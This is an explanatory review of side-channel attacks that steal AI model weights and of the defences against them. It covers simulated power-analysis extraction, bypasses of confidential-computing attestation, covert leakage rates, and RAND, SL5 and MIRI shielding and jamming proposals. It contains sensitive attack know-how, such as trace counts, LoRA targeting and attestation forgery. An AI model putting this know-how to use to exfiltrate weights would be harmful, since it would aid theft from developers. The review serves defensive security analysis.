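A model's architecture also contains much less information than its weights. Designers build networks from a limited set of layer types, and many settings have only a few common values, so a rough signal is often enough to tell which were used. A weight can have thousands of possible values, and a large model has billions of weights.

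### Simulating the theft of a whole network

Even an attacker with a probe on the chip has to work through every layer of the model. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) investigated how hard this would be if measurement were not a problem. Three members of the team, Peter Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom, had also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*.

In one simulated attack, researchers ran trained image-recognition networks in software and calculated every partial sum. They gave the simulated attacker the exact Hamming distance between each partial sum and the previous one, with no noise or misalignment. The attacker knew the architecture and used correlation power analysis to recover one weight at a time, carrying any mistakes forward as in a real theft.

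| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Under the same conditions, an attacker can recover an AES key exactly from fewer than 10 traces. The copies in the table are not exact, and some weights in the eight-layer network were still wrong even with 150,000 traces.

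The attack produced a working copy of VGG-11, but on ResNet-18 it reached the second-to-last layer before it failed, in a run that cost more than $5,000 in computing time. The two networks have almost the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. In VGG-11, the second layer required about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000, and 20,000 were enough for the whole network. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but if the number had kept doubling after the fifth layer, the eleventh would have needed about 320,000. It is hard to tell from these figures how many traces a 100-layer network would need.

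### Less varied data in deeper layers

Correlation power analysis works by comparing many runs in which the known data differ. Ciphers are ideal for this because they scramble their input, so a small change in the message soon affects all the data being processed. In an image classifier, the data become less varied along the way, because it has to give the same answer for thousands of different pictures of cats. In the extreme case, the input to a weight is zero in every run, so the product is zero whatever the weight is, and no number of traces will reveal the weight.

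Attackers can reduce this problem by choosing their inputs well. Ordinary photographs gave far fewer errors in deep layers than the random noise that earlier researchers had used. Because a kernel is applied at many positions in an image, Qaiss and colleagues could also pick, for each weight, the position where the input varied most across the runs. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

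The same effect makes networks with random weights a poor test of a full theft. When the team drew weights at random from −5 to 5, as in *BarraCUDA*, the numbers inside the network grew until they exceeded the largest value the format can hold. With the smaller random weights that programmers normally use to start training, those numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases, every weight the attacker recovered from the fourth or fifth layer onward was wrong. Brosch's team had found that random and trained weights gave similar results, but only for a single layer.

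### Rounding hides small differences

The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers (half precision). This format has only 10 bits for the fraction, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078.

Suppose the partial sum is 8 and the next input is 0.01. If the weight is 0.3, the chip should add 0.003, and if it is 0.2, it should add 0.002. But the next number the chip can store after 8 is about 8.0078, so it rounds both 8.003 and 8.002 to 8. The two weights then give the same partial sum and the same signal. The attacker can tell them apart only in runs where the partial sum is smaller or the input is larger.

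This problem gets worse as a sum goes on, because partial sums tend to grow. For the second weight in a kernel, the correct weight and its nearest neighbour in half precision gave the same partial sum in about half of the team's runs. For later weights, the share approached 100%. Some layers in the eight-layer network add up more than 1,000 products. AES avoids this problem because it works with whole bytes and doesn't round.

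### Adding realistic noise

The team then added random noise to the signal. Small amounts raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to hundreds of thousands. To find a realistic noise level, they simulated the *BarraCUDA* attack with 12.24 million traces and adjusted the noise until the success rate was similar to that of the physical experiment. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850, while the signal, the Hamming distance between two 16-bit numbers, ranges only from 0 to 16.

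At this level, the simulated attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. But it followed the *BarraCUDA* procedure, which calculated each partial sum from the true values of the earlier weights, whereas a thief would have to use their own guesses. *BarraCUDA* therefore showed that weights in the first two layers leak, but not that a thief could recover those layers from scratch.

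Qaiss and colleagues repeated the simulation with a trained EfficientNet-B0, realistic images and no access to the true values. With the same noise and number of traces, the attacker recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second's. Because several conditions changed at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop. Exact recovery is also a strict test, since an approximate weight would often be good enough, but the near-total failure in the second layer suggests that many of the first-layer errors were large enough to matter.

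### How far the simulation applies

The researchers think their current techniques are unlikely to scale to large language models, which are much deeper than ResNet-18 (GPT-3 has 96 layers). They had helped build the attacks they were criticising, so they had little reason to understate the danger. I put more weight on the general difficulty of scaling than on the particular numbers.

The noise estimate is indirect and comes from one experiment on one small board. *Kraken* has since modelled the GPU's activity more accurately and combined several moments that depend on the same weight, while the simulation used only one moment per weight in each trace. Better measurements or better use of each trace would lower the effective noise.

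Rounding may also be a smaller obstacle in practice. When Horvath's team ran Llama on the RTX 4090, the chip multiplied 16-bit numbers but kept the partial sums in 32 bits, which preserves far more of the small differences. Networks with integer weights, like those that *Kraken* attacked, don't round their partial sums this way. Qaiss and colleagues tested neither these networks nor language models. A language model, which chooses among thousands of possible next tokens, may keep more varied data in its deep layers than a classifier with ten possible answers.

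Finally, the simulation covers only correlation power analysis. Fillo and colleagues used a template attack instead, although only on a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, took a different approach that doesn't measure weights directly. They used electromagnetic traces from a microcontroller to tell whether a neuron's total was positive or negative when it reached ReLU. The attacker adjusts the input until the total is almost exactly zero. Each such input gives an equation:

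w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

The attacker knows the inputs x but not the weights w or the bias b. With enough of these equations, the attacker can solve for the weights up to a common scale, which is sufficient for a working copy.

This method copied a network with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of test images. But that result assumed perfect readings of each neuron. In the physical measurements, a single trace gave the right reading 85.9% of the time. Finding one equation takes about 40 readings, so only 0.2% of the equations would be correct. A majority vote over 13 traces per reading would raise the share of correct equations to 96.1%. Coqueret and colleagues needed about 67 million queries even with perfect readings, so the repetition would bring the total to almost 900 million.

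### Easier targets than an exact copy

A thief needs only approximate weights, which is why 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to copy the eight-layer network. Rounding helps because if two weights nearly always lead to the same partial sum, it makes little difference which one the copy contains. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, they found that within a few steps more than 80% of the later partial sums were identical to the originals. ReLU removes other errors because it turns any negative number, right or wrong, into zero.

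Some errors do more damage, such as recovering all of a neuron's weights with the wrong sign. This can happen when the neuron's inputs are all positive or zero, because reversing the sign of every weight then produces almost the same signal. In the last layer, this error makes the copy consistently misclassify one type of image. The attacker can find the error with a few labelled images and reverse the signs again.

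An attacker could also steal only the first layers. They can tell where the extraction starts to fail because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the layers before that point and train the rest on their own data. In the noise-free simulations, recovering more layers substantially reduced the training data needed to approach the original model's accuracy. At the noise level estimated from *BarraCUDA*, though, most of the first layer's weights were recovered incorrectly, so even a partial theft would require better measurements.

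The thief may also have fewer weights to steal if the victim has adapted an open model. Many developers do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices to modify each large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, a typical LoRA setup might train 65,536 new weights, or 0.4% as many. The thief can download the rest. *BarraCUDA* required six minutes of computing per weight. At that rate, 65,536 weights would take about nine months on one machine, or a day on 273 machines.

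Horvath and colleagues suggest LoRA weights as a target for this reason, but in their experiment with Llama they attacked the model's original matrices. The shortcut doesn't work against a company that trained its own model and kept all the weights secret.

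## How security experts rate the threat, and the defences they recommend

Published experiments show what small academic teams can do, but the attackers most likely to try a side channel on a frontier model are intelligence services, which don't publish their results. For its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

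### RAND's expert survey

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre by military force. With the experts' help, it scored the feasibility of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker. These were amateurs; professional opportunists; criminal syndicates and insiders; leading state hackers on routine operations; and the most capable states on their top-priority operations.

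A score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks as well. Working out a useful password from the sound of an employee's typing would count, so a high score for side channels would not mean that anyone can read weights off a chip.

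The scores are also rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND aimed for a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. It singled out side-channel attacks and access to a large stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) as routes on which opinions differed widely. The experts also agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones.

States are probably the attackers that matter most here. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack. The first explicit protection against stray emissions appears at the fourth of five levels, which suggests that the experts saw little danger from attackers matched to lower levels.

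Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to settle. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND accepted some attack routes because several experts vouched for them, without public evidence. These experts may know of successful attacks that outsiders don't, but NATO governments also had inside knowledge during the Cold War and still overspent on shielding.

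### Keys leak faster than weights

RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights directly through a side channel, because the weights are too large and the channel is too slow. But an attacker could instead use a side channel to steal the key that decrypts the stored weights, or a credential that gives access to them, and both are tiny. The table shows how long it would take to leak the key and the weights at three speeds, assuming a 256-bit key and one terabyte of weights.

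| Bits per second | Key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003 seconds | 2.5 years |

*BarraCUDA*, in the first row, comes closest to an attack on the arithmetic. It recovered 9,564 parameters of 16 bits each from ten days of recordings, or about 0.2 bits per second, although the same recordings might have yielded parameters from more layers.

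The faster speeds come from covert channels, in which malicious software or hardware inside the machine deliberately transmits data. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey and proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes several examples, including software that sent 1,000 bits per second down a power line by varying a processor's power consumption. Another program used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. In these cases the attacker has already broken into the machine and only needs to get the data out, so the argument that physical channels are too slow is much weaker.

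A thief may not need the whole terabyte either. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, and that part of a model might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. At 100,000 bits per second, a tenfold reduction would cut the time needed to send out the data from 2.5 years to three months.

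A thief who steals the key still needs the encrypted file, which is large. That file could come from a hacked storage server or a stolen backup, much faster than through any side channel. Key theft is also a more mature technique. RAND cites an attack that used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

RAND's experts gave their views before *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* showed experimentally that weights leak from GPUs. But the simulation study found that copying a deep network takes far more traces than extracting a key. If anything, the case that attackers are more likely to target keys than weights is now stronger.

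### Protection by security level

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that bear on side channels |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Encrypted storage, with keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Separate machines for weights and keys |
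| SL4 | Routine state operations | Basic TEMPEST protection, no devices nearby, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | Noise and delays on connections, constant inference time, protection equivalent to that of top-secret facilities |

The SL3 rule forbids sharing these machines with other organisations or less secure programs. It would block attacks like the one on Intel's matrix unit, which required the attacker to run a program on the victim's server.

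At SL4, devices that hold the weights can't be in the same room as untrusted equipment, in view of a window, or near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. Staff can't bring phones or laptops near them, and technicians remove speakers, cameras and wireless antennas where possible. RAND says these measures protect against only the simplest TEMPEST attacks, but they still rule out any cloud service that doesn't give the developer at least a separate room.

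SL4 also limits how fast data can leave, for example by using low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5% of the weights' size per year, which for a terabyte is roughly 13,000 bits per second. The memory-chip transmitter in MIRI's survey is about eight times faster, and limiting cable bandwidth does not slow a radio signal. Developers who rely on slow cables therefore also need some shielding.

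The SL5 noise and time delays apply to the connections between the protected machines and the outside world, so they hide traffic patterns but not the chip's emissions. Kocher's work suggests that random delays mostly force an attacker to collect more measurements. Constant inference time is a stronger requirement because the running time can't depend on the weights at all, and Intel's matrix unit would not meet it.

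### Progress towards SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes a project to make SL5 achievable, says that current best practice still falls short. The paper also says that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably not be achieved before AI systems can automate AI research.

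The task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including buildings. The rooms would have radio shielding, no wireless devices and normally no windows, and dedicated equipment would condition the power supply to stop anyone analysing the current from outside. Racks that process the most sensitive models would have their own shielded enclosures, built to an NSA specification.

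The draft also forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. This rule suits a company that uses its best model internally for research, but not one that sells access to it online. RAND had tried to allow for online use with hardware modules that would run a model without releasing its weights, but it knew of none that existed.

Ordinary data centres are much further behind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions. A workshop on AI data centres run by NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST has also released a draft analysis and recommendations.

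Thiergart and colleagues credit security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among their contributors, but state that a credit doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. The credits therefore don't commit either company to controlling emissions.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator while a program uses it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights. RAND also specified that the hardware must resist physical attacks, and noted that the GPU versions available in 2024 did not.

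Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed how much this condition matters. They built a device that sits on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 in parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand.

The processor encrypts this traffic, but on current Intel and AMD servers the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same place twice produces the same encrypted result. The team could work out secret keys by watching for these repetitions, without breaking the cipher. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys even from constant-time code, which takes the same steps every time but doesn't hide repeated data.

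On Intel servers, the team extracted a key used for attestation, the process by which a processor proves to a remote customer that it is genuine and has its protections switched on. Someone with the key can forge this proof for an unprotected machine, and the customer may then send that machine secrets, such as a model's weights.

Chuang and colleagues bypassed Nvidia's confidential computing without extracting anything from the GPU. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and so passed Nvidia's check while running AI software without any protection.

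The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October, weeks after the release of two others. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope for these products, and SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. Intel indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but less helpful to a developer who wants confidential computing to defend against those guards, or against a spy who has got past them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products still exclude physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the neighbouring processor to isolate memory and check code. They want AI chips that do this themselves and detect tampering, but say these features take years to develop.

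In the meantime, some services that rely on confidential computing have begun to check that a machine is in a secure location, or to accept only particular processors. Both measures make the services depend on physical security again. A developer with its own guarded building is at less risk, because an attacker would have to open a server and install the device. But anyone who could do that would probably find it easier to steal keys than weights.

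Confidential computing wouldn't stop a power or electromagnetic attack on the arithmetic even if the hardware were tamper-proof, because the chip still computes with unencrypted weights.

### Hiding the arithmetic

Masking could protect the multiplications themselves. The chip would split each weight w into a random number r and the remainder w − r, then multiply the input x by each part:

x · r + x · (w − r) = x · w

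With suitable whole-number arithmetic and a fresh r for every run, neither part reveals the weight on its own. But every multiplication becomes two, which would roughly double most of the work in a large model, and the chip would also need a constant supply of random numbers. Activation functions such as ReLU are harder to mask because they depend on the complete total, which the chip must avoid reassembling. In floating point, the two parts may also not add up to exactly the right answer because of rounding.

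Shuffling adds less arithmetic, because the products in a sum can be computed in any order. If a sum has 1,000 products in random order, a given product appears at the moment the attacker expects in only one trace in 1,000. The correlation falls by a factor of 1,000, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of up to a million. An attacker who adds up the signal over the whole sum can recover much of this loss. Shuffling's larger drawback is that a random order would disrupt the fixed schedules that make GPUs fast by running thousands of operations together.

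### Shielding and jamming

Shielding does not require changing the computation. According to MIRI, some enclosures built to the NSA's specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. A millimetre of steel blocks radio waves at memory-chip frequencies almost completely, but the openings for power, cooling and optical cables are harder to shield.

MIRI proposes to get round this by combining cheap enclosures with jamming. The system is meant to verify an international agreement on AI. Inspectors would monitor the optical cables of a data centre they don't control, and the owner might try to smuggle data past them, perhaps using transmitters hidden inside the servers. The aim is to limit total leakage to a few thousand bits per second, rather than to stop every leak. At 5,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than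 three years.

The limit comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the fastest rate at which any channel can carry information:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. The defender can reduce C by weakening the signal with shielding or by adding noise with a jammer. These defences can limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second only if they make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

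In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds a group of eight racks. Cables, air and water pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends. A jammer inside the enclosure drowns out the servers' signals. Inspectors use a nearby antenna to check for hidden transmissions, and because they know the jammer's pattern, they can subtract it from what the antenna receives. Cooling water falls through air inside a tank, which interrupts any sound or electrical signal travelling along the pipes.

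Power cables are harder to protect. Commercial TEMPEST filters block high frequencies but have to let the power through, and typically leave a usable band of several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group could in theory carry a combined 640,000 to 4.3 million bits per second. At the higher rate, leaking a terabyte would take about three weeks. The proposal therefore adds noise to the power lines too.

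The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Doubling the arithmetic would cost far more, but the estimate excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

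A developer protecting its own weights would have an easier task in one respect, because it controls the building and doesn't have to suspect the owner. But MIRI's design depends partly on deterrence, since a government loses if it is caught cheating even once. Deterrence would be weaker against spies, who can often try again after a failed attempt. A limit of a few thousand bits per second also wouldn't protect keys, which could leak in a fraction of a second, so the developer would need to protect those separately.

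### Design secrets

Descriptions of architectures and training methods are also small enough to leak through a slow channel. A 20-kilobyte description of a new design would take less than two days to leak at one bit per second. ModelSpy has already recovered architectures by radio, though a list of layers leaves out much of what is needed to build and train a frontier model.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to knowledge of AI algorithms. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the latest methods could therefore save years of work and a great deal of computing, and use those methods in new models. Stealing weights would give the rival only the trained model and whatever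 they could infer from it about its design.

These secrets also exist in many more places than weights do, including code, documents, conversations and employees' screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include emission-shielded facilities in the top two of their five levels. But their experts rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or listening to careless talk, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including those who could not mount a TEMPEST operation.
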